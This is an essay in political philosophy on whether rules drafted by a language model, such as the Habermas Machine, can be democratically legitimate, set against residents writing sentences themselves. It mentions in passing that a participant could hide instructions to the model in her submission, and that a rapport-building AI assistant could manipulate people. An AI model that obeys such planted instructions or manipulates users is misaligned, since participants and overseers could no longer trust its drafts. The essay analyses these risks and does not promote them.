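Deliberative democrats think public decisions are legitimate when they result from argument among free and equal citizens, so it isn't enough to collect what people already want, however many take part. Everyone in a country could send the commission a sentence or a paragraph without anyone having to explain the rule to anyone else, and the process would then lack the argument that deliberative democrats think matters most.

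Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that self-government depends on mutual justification. Citizens coerce one another through the policies they adopt, so they must justify those policies to one another with reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. To the extent that they succeed, they can see themselves as "colegislators". Neither writing a text nor voting for it makes someone a colegislator in this sense.

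Both versions of the chatbot assembly do badly by this standard. Suppose a resident wants the chatbot to mention court challenges that judges have dismissed. In version A, she submits a sentence saying so and learns that 31 people voted for it. In version B, she includes the request in her paragraph and finds that the winning draft leaves it out. In both versions, nobody has to tell her why the chatbot shouldn't mention dismissed cases, or listen to her reply.

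### Owning a law without writing it

Lafont wants citizens to be able to identify with the laws that coerce them and endorse these laws as their own. This condition is weaker than authorship. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019), she writes that avoiding sheer coercion "does not require that one literally be an author of the laws" (quoted in Robert Goodin's *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, 2020). It does require that people can obey the laws because they see why these are at least reasonable. Lafont therefore replaces premise 1 with a condition that a machine's draft could meet, as long as the people it binds can learn the reasons for it and dispute them.

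In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) illustrates the duty to give reasons with a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The mother is sure his arguments are wrong, but she still owes him an answer, because otherwise he can only obey. By answering, she also risks finding that his arguments are better than hers, as might have happened if she had forbidden him a vegan diet instead.

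Even unanimous approval might not satisfy Lafont, who, as Goodin notes, thinks it is not good enough for people to endorse the same policy for different reasons. One resident might want the chatbot to name the certifying body because this will reassure voters, and another because voters will then know whom to sue. Both would approve the postal worker's sentence, and neither version would reveal that they disagree about its purpose.

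Habermas (2020), in *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, praises the book but doubts Lafont's distinction between finding the right policy and justifying it to those who must obey it. He thinks the distinction works for disputes about facts but not for disputes about norms, because successfully justifying a norm already ends in a shared conviction that the norm is equally in everyone's interest. If he is right, an engineer or a model could not justify the chatbot's rule alone and then announce it to everyone else. Lafont replies that people do judge reasons as they come to understand them, but that a majority has a further duty to answer those it is about to coerce. On both views, drafting an excellent rule does not by itself justify it to the people who must obey it.

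### Blind deference

The people outside the assembly are in a worse position than the resident who lost, since they had no chance to say anything. Lafont objects to letting mini-publics make binding decisions because this would require everyone else to defer to them blindly. To avoid misunderstandings, she distinguishes three ways in which deference can be blind:

- Deference is politically blind if a person has no reason to expect the decision to match what she would choose after thinking about it with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way.
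- Deference is reflectively blind if a person has no reason of any kind for deferring to this particular agent.
- Deference is informationally blind if a person knows nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects only to deference that is politically blind. Someone who knows nothing about election law can follow the advice of a party or trade union whose values she shares without deferring blindly, even if she is mistaken about the party.

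Lafont argues that unless the assembly is unanimous, an outsider has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does. If the assembly adopts its rule by 62 votes to 38, for example, she can't base her trust in the result on the members being ordinary people like her, because the 38 who voted against it are ordinary people too. Lafont also worries about referendums in which voters without an opinion follow an assembly's advice. A policy that would have won 65% of the vote might then win 80%, which would give a false impression of its support and make life harder for its opponents.

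Like Lovett and Zuehl's argument against lottocracy, this objection applies equally to versions A and B. Lafont does not want to abolish such assemblies. She compares them to newspapers, which can improve public debate even though most people don't write for them. The commission could publish the assembly's reasons and leave the decision to the public or its elected representatives, and campaigners could use those reasons to pressure politicians.

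Jane Mansbridge, another theorist of deliberative democracy, thinks that deference and legitimacy both come in degrees. On her view, citizens can decide to hand some decisions to another body, and they aren't deferring blindly if they authorised it and can take the power back. Lafont replies that people can freely choose to defer blindly. Citizens who authorise a dictator to make all their decisions don't live in a democracy just because they can dismiss the dictator later. This is a good answer to the claim that permission alone is enough, but it has less force against a single assembly when voters can still get its rule changed.

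Goodin bases his reply on judgement instead of permission. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain partly because they judge that an orderly evacuation needs someone to coordinate it. Patients follow a doctor's advice because they judge that the doctor knows more than they do. Similarly, he argues that citizens who defer to an institution after assessing it for themselves aren't deferring blindly. He adds that nobody may demand such deference from people who aren't convinced by the case for it.

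He gives two examples of citizens who accept majority decisions. One has studied a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible. The other believes that majorities are the most likely to be correct, and cares about correctness above all. Lafont agrees that the first citizen isn't deferring blindly, because that citizen expects the decisions to match her own values. Lafont thinks the second citizen is deferring blindly, because a correct decision might conflict with everything else that citizen believes.

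Lafont supports this with the example of a majority that votes to allow gene editing of human embryos. The reason might be that gene editing is harmless in general, or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and these reasons have different consequences for other questions. A citizen who knows only that the majority is probably right can't tell which of her other beliefs to revise, so she can obey the decision but can't make it her own.

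This seems too strict for many ordinary rules, which people follow contentedly without knowing why officials chose them. It is more convincing where a rule needs interpretation, because someone who doesn't know the reason for the rule can't say what it requires. If the assembly left dismissed court cases out of the chatbot's answers because it thought they would mislead people, it might also want to leave out a case that the plaintiff withdrew. If it left them out only to keep the answers short, a withdrawn case that everyone is talking about might deserve a mention.

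Goodin's best example is the Deliberative Poll, in which organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give its members information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. One took place before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants initially opposed letting Parliament choose the president by a two-thirds majority, but came to prefer this to a direct election. They concluded that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election would probably produce a party politician. Someone who shared their original view and saw the result on television could reasonably suppose that she would have changed her mind too. Goodin concedes to Lafont that this doesn't justify simply following the majority of participants, and holds that the outsider should look at whether people who shared her original view changed their minds.

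Version B would give outsiders more evidence here. The residents write down their opinions before ranking drafts, so the commission could report how people with each initial view voted. Version A produces only sentences and votes. But the Australians changed their minds after hearing one another's arguments, while the residents in version B would have read only a machine's wording. An outsider would want to know whether the reasons or the phrasing had changed the residents' minds.

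If a language model predicted a citizen's choices very accurately, she would have good reason to expect its decisions to match her own, so deferring to it would not be politically blind by Lafont's definition. The agents on HABERMOLT, which deliberate for absent users, might one day be that accurate. Yet a person who doesn't know what her agent has agreed to is hardly governing herself. Lafont's gene-editing argument supplies the missing condition that she must know the decision and the reasons for it, since she can't otherwise fit it into the rest of her beliefs.

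### Opinions without an argument

Critics of AI-mediated deliberation often start by noting that the participants never talk to one another. Palomo Hernández observes that people take part in the Habermas Machine's procedure only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate what the machine has written, and always alone. Using a distinction from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, he calls them "political patients" rather than political agents, because they provide input for the machine rather than using it to support their own discussion.

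The residents in version A also work alone and take part only twice, to write a sentence and to vote. If being a political patient means never having to argue with anyone, they are patients too. The problem is the lack of discussion, which an assembly could fix under either version by having the residents meet before they vote. Palomo Hernández says that many of his criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation, though he thinks AI reproduces or worsens the problems.

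One part of his complaint does concern drafting. To write a compromise, a person has to work out what her opponents could accept, and why. In version A, anyone who wants to submit a winning sentence has a reason to try, although many won't. In version B, the model does this for everyone. Palomo Hernández says the machine makes the participants' skill in argument unnecessary, and this would still be partly true even if they talked beforehand.

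He also argues that when participants change their minds, the cause can't be an exchange of arguments, so it must be the machine's prediction of what they will find acceptable. The evidence doesn't establish this. A group statement can contain reasons that the machine took from other participants' opinions, and a reader who is persuaded by them has learned something from those participants, although she can't question them about it.

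In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra describes people sitting in isolated pods and making policy through a machine, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind an opponent's position, so a system that removes them also removes some of the most valuable parts of deliberation. He notes that the DeepMind researchers measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without measuring respect or trust, it is hard to tell whether participants had moved closer together or had merely found wording they could all accept.

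In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues respond to this criticism by accepting that digital mediation loses much of the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet. But people who write privately may be more honest because they don't have to worry about what the group will think of them. The researchers also distinguish between deliberations meant to reconcile people and those meant mainly to settle the text of a document. They consider it an open question whether trust between participants is necessary for a good proposal, or for people to go on accepting it.

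A country with a disputed referendum seems to need both reconciliation and a text. Privacy might be especially valuable there because a resident who doubts her own party's story could say so without her neighbours knowing. But if supporters of the two sides never meet, each side can still believe the other is acting in bad faith, even after both have approved the same rule. This is also true of version A.

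Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but is concerned about what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine produces, whom that agreement includes and what happens to people's practical autonomy. As Zaghouani interprets the argument, people lose communicative autonomy when they can't contest how a system represents them. This argument does apply to drafting. In version A, nobody restates a resident's view, so nobody can misstate it, though the others may ignore it. In version B, every view reaches the others in the model's words. The private critiques let residents complain to the model about this, but don't let them tell the rest of the assembly that the model misstated their view.

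### Agreement as a goal and as an orientation

Palomo Hernández thinks the DeepMind researchers misread Habermas when they treated agreement as the outcome of good deliberation. The dispute affects what a drafting machine should be designed to do.

Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way. People who argue sincerely have to be open to agreeing, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose a position. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas requires only this openness and not that a discussion end in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas describes consensus as "unattainable". A discussion that ends with two clear and well-argued positions may have gone very well.

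Habermas's commentary on Lafont supports this reading. He writes that the deliberative character of public debate is "not measured by the consensus reached" but by the participants' orientation to truth and the quality of an open-ended conflict of opinions. Citizens normally contribute well-informed disagreement, which then shows up in election results. They need to share a background agreement on the basic idea of their constitution, but can leave almost everything else in dispute.

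The researchers' reading does have some basis, since the same commentary contains the claim that a successful justification of a norm ends in a conviction shared by everyone involved. Habermas therefore does treat agreement as part of what it means for an argument about a norm to succeed. But people have to agree because of the reasons, so a procedure that produces agreement in some other way doesn't achieve what he had in mind.

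Palomo Hernández concludes that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as necessary, because a machine that produced none would have failed. He also objects that it presents its result as final, when democratic decisions should always be open to challenge. Tessler and colleagues describe a more flexible aim. They use "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement of common ground could therefore record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a later debate. They also present the machine's outputs as proposals that people may criticise or reject. But most of the statements in the 2024 experiments were written on the group's behalf in the first person plural and set out shared views. Palomo Hernández's criticism therefore applies more to the system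 they tested than to the one they now describe.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers' idea of fairness is utilitarian, since the machine adds up everyone's expected agreement and picks the statement with the highest total. This describes a 2022 predecessor, whereas the later system combines rankings. Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up strengths of preference assumes that they can be compared between people and may reward exaggeration. The change doesn't answer Palomo Hernández's deeper complaint that deliberation should let people reflect on what they ought to want before anyone counts their preferences.

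Version A also favors agreement, because the sentence with the widest support wins, but it selects among texts that people wrote for their own reasons, whereas the texts in version B are also written to win agreement. Version A leaves a record of the conflict, since anyone can look up the losing sentences and see that 31 people wanted the chatbot to mention dismissed cases. In version B, those 31 may find a softened form of their view in the winning text, which gives them some influence but makes their objection harder to see.

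An assembly could change this and still use the machine. Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a line naming the value conflicts it hasn't resolved. For the chatbot assembly, one such conflict might be the residents' disagreement about whether dismissed cases inform people or mislead them. The commission could publish the line beside the rule rather than in it, so that the people who lost could cite it when the question came up again.

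### Politics without parties, and text without a speaker

Some critics object more to the absence of non-participants than to what happens between participants. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, whose joint argument Zaghouani summarises, accuse enthusiasts of "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix political problems. They think it depoliticises deliberation by turning conflicts between social groups into technical problems of scale or bias, and that it cuts out intermediaries such as parties, unions and social movements, through which people with little individual power can act together. Palomo Hernández also points out that the Habermas Machine has no role for any collective body and no link to the wider public.

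All of this applies to version A, whose residents also come as individuals with no organisation behind them. The organisers might even defend this, since the public distrusts the parties after a disputed count. The critics would answer that the parties will still be in conflict when the residents go home, and that a rule made without the parties may not survive that conflict. This is a serious argument against relying on mini-publics, but it does not support having their members write the text.

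Palomo Hernández's concern about ownership is different. He suspects that a company like Google gains from this kind of research because it makes AI look beneficial and so weakens the demand for regulation. His evidence is the company's interests rather than anything in the drafts. Still, the commission needs a company's model to produce its candidate statements in version B but not in version A.

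Sætra raises a problem that depends on who drafts the text. Participants in the DeepMind experiments tended to see the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. He worries that people who think a text is neutral will examine it less critically, and that they may come to see the machine as a solution to their disagreement rather than a help in discussing it, which he fears would make it a "consensus machine". He also suggests that people might judge the same words differently if they think a machine wrote them, since they may see it as having no emotions or strategic motives.

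The two versions of the assembly would be a good test of this suggestion because they end with the same sentence. When the residents in version A read the postal worker's proposal, they may wonder which side its author is on and look for a trick in the words "still open". The residents in version B may read the same words as a fair summary of the law. If so, version B would get more approval with less scrutiny, and that approval would be weaker evidence that the residents had understood the rule and found it reasonable. This matters especially to deliberative democrats because they value approval only as a response to reasons.

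Suspicion can also lead residents to reject a good sentence because they dislike the person who wrote it, and judging a text by its author is a poor way of responding to reasons. In version A, an assembly could reduce this problem by hiding the authors' names. In version B, it could ask someone to argue against each draft before the vote, so that nobody mistakes a compromise for a neutral fact.

### The case for mediation at scale

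Defenders of AI mediation can reply that these criticisms compare it with a kind of discussion that most citizens never get. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, argues that it is very difficult to combine political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation, a problem he calls a "trilemma". A national vote lets everyone take part equally, but doesn't require anyone to think carefully about the issue. Online forums let many people discuss an issue, but organised or confident groups can dominate them. A Deliberative Poll gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but has room for only a few hundred people.

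Tessler and colleagues argue that language models could ease the trilemma, chiefly because they can read so much. A human mediator can't combine a thousand written opinions in a reasonable time. Platforms such as Polis can handle very large groups but miss much of the reasoning behind people's votes, which a model can also take in. The researchers mention the American system for allocating donor kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates redesigned through public consultation. The redesign won wide praise but took 20 years.

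They recognise that a single statement for thousands of people might be bland or include opinions nobody held, and that no participant could easily check it. They suggest building the statement in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of 10, and the machine would write a statement of each table's common ground. It would then combine these statements in groups of 10, and finally combine the 10 results. This would produce 111 statements, and each resident could compare her own table's statement with the nine other opinions that went into it.

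The stages make the process easier to check, but they could exclude minority views. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents want the chatbot to mention dismissed cases, and one of them sits at each table, outnumbered nine to one. If every table's statement drops the point, it never reaches the second stage. The experiments are somewhat reassuring because the machine gave minority views extra weight after reading the critiques, but the researchers have not tested whether this would hold through three rounds of combination.

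The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who has long defended the wisdom of large groups, is more hopeful about combining deliberation with mass participation. She imagines AI making it manageable to run either mass online deliberation or many mini-publics with rotating members. Palomo Hernández quotes her admission that this means we must "let go the ideal of all minds engaged in one common deliberation" and accept an approximation. He thinks using the Habermas Machine for this purpose would reduce the standard for deliberation to a minimum.

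Landemore's concession may be less damaging than it appears. No country has ever held a single conversation among all its citizens, and deliberative theorists don't require one. Lafont herself describes deliberation as happening over time, in many places and among different people, and she rejects the idea that it must resemble a face-to-face meeting. Thousands of overlapping assemblies would fit that description quite well, provided people in them answered one another.

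Involving more people would also weaken the charge of blind deference, since fewer people would have to accept a decision they had no part in. But how much it helps depends on what the additional people do. Ten million people who each type a paragraph and then rank some drafts have more influence than ten million who do nothing. They still haven't given one another any reasons, and the same would be true if they all wrote candidate sentences as in version A.

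Fishkin himself regards mini-publics as a second-best strategy for societies in which most people can't deliberate well. Lafont doesn't object to second-best strategies, but she argues that a society can't get closer to self-government by having a few people decide and expecting the rest to follow. Tessler and colleagues could accept this, because they want to enlarge the group that takes part. They also suggest uses of AI that involve no group statement, such as helping people learn about an issue or put their views into words before they meet. Someone who finds writing difficult might gain more from such help than from the right to submit a sentence unaided. The researchers warn, though, that an AI assistant that builds rapport with people could also manipulate them.

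### Keeping models out of the decision

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups around shared concerns and hold leaders to account. They base this view on how well various experimental systems serve the values that make democracy worth having, including equal standing, participation and the peaceful acceptance of defeat.

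They have two main objections to systems that generate statements for people to approve. The first is that politics doesn't usually suffer from a shortage of proposals. A machine's statement may win wide support because it is too vague to offend anyone, or because the participants in an experiment have little at stake and are inclined to compromise. They expect that in a real contest, people would soon sort the machine's proposals by ideology, as they do with other political proposals. This is plausible for a national debate, but less so for an assembly of 100 people with a few hours to write, who may well fail to produce the compromise most of them would prefer.

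Their second objection is about the people who lose. After a majority vote, anyone can recount the ballots and see why the result came out as it did, which gives the losers a reason to accept it. Nobody can similarly check how a language model turned a set of opinions into a statement. The same opinions might produce a different statement on another run, and the model might be biased. A participant might even hide instructions to the model in her paragraph. Lazar and Manuali mention a project in which 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. They point out that this leaves 16% who saw some significant difference, and that people would probably be harder to please if more depended on the outcome.

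Version B answers part of this objection, because the residents hold a real vote on the drafts and anyone can recount it. But they can't check how those few drafts reached the ballot. In version A they can, because residents submitted every sentence on it. This criticism therefore does concern drafting, and no amount of discussion among the residents would resolve it. A human mediator's choices are no easier to reproduce, but the residents could at least question the mediator and compare the answers with what they remember saying.

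Lazar and Manuali are more open to models that summarise what people have said, provided the summaries are accurate. They cite evidence that models can subtly change the meaning of public comments and that they pick up common points better than rare but important ones. This evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier, and later models may do much better. They also think that, however accurate the models are, a citizen can't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent, and people lose something when they no longer change their minds through direct contact with those who disagree. This concern counts heavily against HABERMOLT, somewhat less against version B, and to some extent against version A, whose residents have no such contact either.

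They also say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when someone sets conversational norms for a chatbot. Lafont's argument likewise starts from coercion, and the commission's chatbot doesn't coerce anyone. A citizen who dislikes its answers can look elsewhere. But it tells people who won a vote on behalf of a public body, and they may rely on it when deciding whether to accept a government that can coerce them. The duty to give reasons is surely weaker here than for a criminal law, but it is stronger than for a shop's chatbot.

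If the commission followed Lazar and Manuali's advice, residents could use a model to look up election law, translate one another's paragraphs or find the strongest objection to their own view. They would then discuss the question, write the candidate sentences themselves and vote. This would keep version A's open ballot and add the exchange of reasons that both versions lack. A deliberative democrat with no objection to machine drafting could also let the model enter a sentence in the same ballot, for the residents to debate like any other.

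## Legitimacy without authorship

On an open ballot, residents can vote down a sentence or propose an alternative, whether a neighbour or a machine wrote it. Some philosophers think this kind of power makes a rule legitimate, while others base legitimacy on things that have even less to do with writing laws. All of them reject premise 1 or accept only a weak form of it.

The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy* states the premise that nobody may rightly exercise authority over people without recognising them as the makers of its rules. Anyone who rejects this needs another explanation of what is wrong with a general who decrees a tax at gunpoint. The main alternatives are that nobody can check the general, that he stands above everyone else, and that generals tend to govern badly.

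### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2002) prefers to think of democracy as a system that makes government act on public reasons, rather than as a people that gives laws to itself. Public reasons are considerations that come up in policy debates and that everyone accepts as relevant and expects others to accept, even if they disagree about how much each should count. In the chatbot assembly, "voters need to know who certified the result" could be a public reason, but "this wording will help our side" could not.

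A government can overlook a policy that public reasons support, or adopt an unsupported one because a majority or a well-connected elite wants it. Elections and referendums guard against oversights by prompting people to look for proposals that the public might back, and Pettit compares the people in this role to an author. To guard against unsupported policies, individuals and groups need to be able to take objections to someone impartial who can change the decision. Pettit compares them in this role to an editor, who can amend or reject what others write.

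Pettit describes the author as the collective people, who act together, and the editors as the plural people, who act separately. Pairing each role with each way of acting gives four combinations. His examples cover three of them, if Harrington's popular assembly counts as the people acting together, and version A suggests an example of the fourth.

| | As author | As editor |
|---|---|---|
| The people together | Elections and referendums | An assembly that accepts or rejects a senate's proposals |
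| Individuals and groups | A resident who submits her own sentence | Someone who challenges a law in court |

An editor can control an article without changing a word. If she rewrites a paragraph or sends the piece back, her control is active. If she reads it, finds nothing wrong and prints it unchanged, she has virtual control, because she could have stepped in if it had been bad, and she shares responsibility for it with the writer. Pettit also describes inhibitory control, which an editor has when writers censor themselves to avoid trouble with her.

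### A ghostwriter or a contributor

One defence of version B is that the model is the residents' ghostwriter. Pettit has remarked that a ghost-written report can still be under its author's control. Suppose a minister tells a ghostwriter what a report should argue, reads the chapters as they arrive and sends back the ones she dislikes. She has active control over the chapters she sends back and virtual control over the rest, and people would rightly treat the report as hers. The residents in version B likewise brief the model with their paragraphs, criticise its leading draft and vote on the revision.

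But the minister has one set of aims, while the residents give the model a hundred conflicting briefs. The model has to settle those conflicts, which a minister would do herself. The residents' virtual control also covers only changes that would have made them vote differently, so the model keeps some of the freedom that a sole proposer has.

A more modest defence is that the model is a contributor and the residents are its editors. The Habermas Machine gives its users an odd kind of inhibitory control, because its simulated election discards drafts that it predicts the group will dislike, just as a nervous journalist leaves out whatever she expects her editor to reject. But an editor who suspects that a journalist has held something back can ask to see it, while participants never see most of the machine's drafts.

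Residents who choose from a few drafts do not have full editorial control. An editor can reject every draft, but residents can do so only if the ballot offers "none of these". An editor can also change the text herself, while residents can only request changes through their critiques, and the model may not carry them out. Members of a Habermas Machine group can at least go back to the earlier winner if they dislike the revision. An editor in Pettit's sense judges a text by public reasons, but a resident doesn't have to explain her ranking and may favour the draft that helps her party.

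People outside the assembly also need a way to challenge the rule later. Suppose a citizen discovers that the chatbot is leaving out an important court ruling because of how the rule defines an "open" case. By then the assembly will have disbanded, and neither version gives her anyone to complain to. The commission could appoint an independent panel to hear such complaints and send the rule back if necessary.

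Pettit might say that the assembly already gives outsiders some control. The blog post *democracy setup and control* (2007) explains his distinction between deputies, who have an electoral incentive to respond to the public's will, and proxies, who indicate that will without that incentive. People chosen by lot are proxies, and Pettit counts them as a form of popular control. A defender of version B could call the model a proxy too, since the commission sets it up to express what the residents have in common. But a fair lottery gives us reason to expect the members to resemble the public, while we have to test a model to learn whether its drafts resemble the opinions it receives.

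Version A also gives its residents little editorial control. They can submit rivals to the postal worker's sentence, but they cannot amend it and have no chance to criticise it before the vote. Individuals therefore have more power as authors in version A than in version B, but slightly less as editors.

Pettit thinks a democracy needs its citizens to be both authors and editors. Editors can only respond to the drafts they are given, so if no draft tells the chatbot to decline to answer, residents who want that rule can keep rejecting drafts without getting it. Authors may be the majority that needs checking. If 70 residents from the winning side wrote and passed a rule that hides every court challenge, the other 30 would need somewhere to take their objection.

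An assembly that uses a model could recover some of the author's role by issuing guidelines before the model writes anything, as editors do for their writers. For example, the residents could require every set of drafts to include one under which the chatbot declines to answer and another that mentions dismissed cases.

### Whether the people become a new master

Niko Kolodny, drawing on work by Thomas Simpson, objects that popular control replaces one master with another. If the people are organised well enough to check the state, they seem to form a body that nobody checks, and every individual is at its mercy.

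Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers with the example of life-savers on a beach. They have ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current, and carry these out as a team. A local council can make a new plan for whatever comes up. Pettit thinks the people who vote in elections and challenge laws are more like the life-savers, because they have set procedures for a few tasks and no general ability to decide what to do to someone. This is a good reply for those tasks, but it weakens as referendums cover more subjects. The chatbot assembly resembles the council because it makes a new rule, though on only one subject. The objection applies equally to versions A and B.

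Pettit also offers a test of whether popular control protects each person. People who dislike a decision, such as a plan to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think it was just tough luck. It doesn't matter if some official bore them ill will, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision.

Version A passes the tough-luck test more easily than version B, because a losing resident can look at all the sentences and votes and see that hers was less popular. In version B, she also has to consider whether someone set up the model to keep her view out of the drafts. She would have better reason to call her loss tough luck if the commission gave the same paragraphs to another company's model and got much the same drafts.

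### Nobody above anybody else

Kolodny (2014) argues in *Rule Over None II* that people have a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that democracy helps to satisfy it. On this view, the general's tax is objectionable because it makes everyone else the general's inferior. The value of democracy then has little to do with authorship, and Kolodny denies that it lies in realising a kind of autonomy or self-government.

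Only a natural person can be someone's superior in this sense. Pettit reports that Kolodny considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. Ranking her below a language model would presumably be a similar mistake, however much its drafts influenced her country's rules. But Kolodny says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and the same is true of a technology company. The possible superiors in version B are the people who decide how to train the model and those who write its instructions.

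Kolodny thinks officials can hold power without becoming superior to others if they use it only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions and answer to the public, and if citizens have equal influence over what they do. Equal influence means that everyone has the same opportunity for informed, autonomous influence over the decision. For formal voting procedures, Kolodny gives a more precise test. Two people have equal influence if their votes would be equally likely to decide the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely.

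Suppose the 100 residents vote yes or no on a draft that needs 51 votes. A resident's vote decides the outcome when exactly 50 of the other 99 vote yes, and the chance of this is

$$\frac{\binom{99}{50}}{2^{99}}\approx 0.08$$

Every resident has the same 8% chance, so the vote passes the test even if there is only one draft. An engineer who wrote the model's instructions has no vote, but may have influenced the rule more than any resident did. The test doesn't capture this influence because it measures only votes. Kolodny acknowledges that a system with rampant gerrymandering, in which politicians draw districts to favour their own party, could also pass.

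The broader requirement of equal opportunity does distinguish the two versions. The postal worker had more influence than the others in version A, but everyone had the same chance to write a winning sentence. In version B, the people who set up the model had an opportunity that no resident had. Version A is therefore more legitimate by this standard, although version B would have the same defect if a civil servant wrote the drafts instead of the model.

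This inequality of power may not be a serious defect in a single assembly. Kolodny thinks an inequality of power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is "tempered", for example because it is brief, covers few matters or is easy to escape. An engineer's influence over one sentence for one chatbot is brief and narrow, unlike the influence of the people who run a model that drafts rules for every assembly in the country.

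In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order*, Sharp (2024) asks whether the book adequately explains why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. Kolodny relies on the extreme examples of slavery and caste, but Zuehl has pointed out that these are wrong for so many reasons that their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined". A defender of Kolodny could answer that his theory covers cases in which nobody has power over anyone else, as when one group gets less respect than another for no good reason. Sharp also suggests that egalitarians should be open to ways of reducing political hierarchy other than representative democracy, which would leave room for assemblies chosen by lot and possibly for machine drafters.

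### An outside arbitrator

In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses equality to explain why people should obey democratic laws they think are mistaken. The argument begins with personal relationships. A husband and wife are not equals if he decides where the children go to school and where the family goes on holiday, and she could not exercise equal control even if she wanted to. This is true however well he decides. Spouses who want to be equals refuse to use advantages such as a higher salary to get their way.

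Citizens also need common rules, and they disagree about what these should be. If the powerful act on their own views, the result depends on who has more power. Citizens can avoid this by treating the result of a procedure as binding, provided nobody has more control over the procedure than anyone else. Viehoff gives the example of a tax code with millions of payers. One taxpayer might be right that the code would be better with an exemption for her alone, and she could create that exemption by not paying. But she would be using a power over the common rules that the others lack.

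This argument does not require citizens to rule themselves. Viehoff allows that they could settle their disputes by flipping a coin or submitting to an impartial third party. The third party has more power than they do, but because she is not part of their relationship, her power does not make them unequal to one another. A language model seems well suited to this role, since it is not a spouse, employer or neighbour of any citizen. If it is impartial, versions A and B do not differ in legitimacy on Viehoff's theory, and the residents could even let the model issue the rule without a vote.

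Critics will think a theory with this consequence leaves out something essential, as Lovett and Zuehl do in their example of the legislative algorithm. Viehoff replies that there may be other reasons to set up a democracy, such as better decisions or the value of taking part in politics, but that the duty to obey it comes from equality. Viehoff also holds that an equal procedure can lose its authority if it is too likely to reach bad decisions, which gives another reason not to govern by coin flip. The reply is consistent, but it makes self-rule an optional benefit, and people who accept premise 1 think self-rule matters much more than that.

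### The people who own and run the model

A model is a poor arbitrator if people at the company that makes it have a stake in the dispute. Staff may have voted in the referendum, and executives may prefer one of the parties. If they can influence the drafts, they have more control over the common rules than their fellow citizens do, which is what Viehoff wants to prevent.

Hiring a foreign company would reduce this problem, because its staff would be outsiders, but it might create another. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already threaten republican liberty, or freedom from unaccountable power, partly because they let company executives and foreign parties influence elections. It argues that state institutions cannot hold these companies accountable because they operate across many countries and innovate too quickly. For a republican such as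 Pettit, an outsider or a company as a whole can dominate people just as a fellow citizen can.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) is more cautious. It treats power over others as presumptively in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-determination, but allows that it may still be justified overall. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) similarly asks whether the power algorithms exercise is morally defensible. On this approach, the commission may use company models, but it must justify giving a company influence over public rules and show what limits it has set.

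Pettit's account of power suggests where those limits should be. He distinguishes an existing agent who can interfere at will from the mere possibility that such an agent might appear. If the company runs the model on its own computers and can alter it whenever it likes, it already has the power to slant the drafts, even if it never does. If the commission runs a fixed copy that the company cannot reach, that power passes to the commission, but voters have more control over a public body than over a company.

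It would be an exaggeration to say that the company dominates each resident. Pettit counts agenda-setting as interference, because it can remove options from a person's choice. But he thinks an agent dominates a person, rather than just one of her choices, only when it has power over her basic liberties, such as her freedom to speak or move house. Slanting the drafts of a chatbot's rule would not usually affect those liberties.

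Both theories have difficulty with a slant that nobody knows about. According to Pettit, an agent unaware of its means of interfering doesn't yet have the power to interfere. He describes Kolodny's inferiority as something people must register, for instance because the stronger party welcomes the inequality or the weaker party submits to it. So if a model favours one kind of rule without its makers or users noticing, nobody dominates the residents or is their superior, though the rule still depends on something they never chose. Kolodny says hidden power of this sort tends to come to light, and Pettit agrees that domination may then follow. This gives the commission a reason to look for a slant early, but doesn't explain what is wrong while the slant remains hidden.

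The egalitarians Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that governments can promote freedom and equality by using automated systems to avoid human discretion, because this reduces domination and hierarchy among people. The argument is strongest when a system applies a rule that people have already settled, as when it calculates a benefit that an official might otherwise refuse to a claimant she dislikes. Drafting a rule unavoidably involves discretion, so using a model to draft one moves some of that discretion to whoever trained the model and wrote its instructions.

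### Good rules, whoever drafts them

Instrumental theories judge a political system by its results. Richard Arneson, in *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government must be democratic. But he thinks that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On this view, who writes the laws matters only if it affects those consequences.

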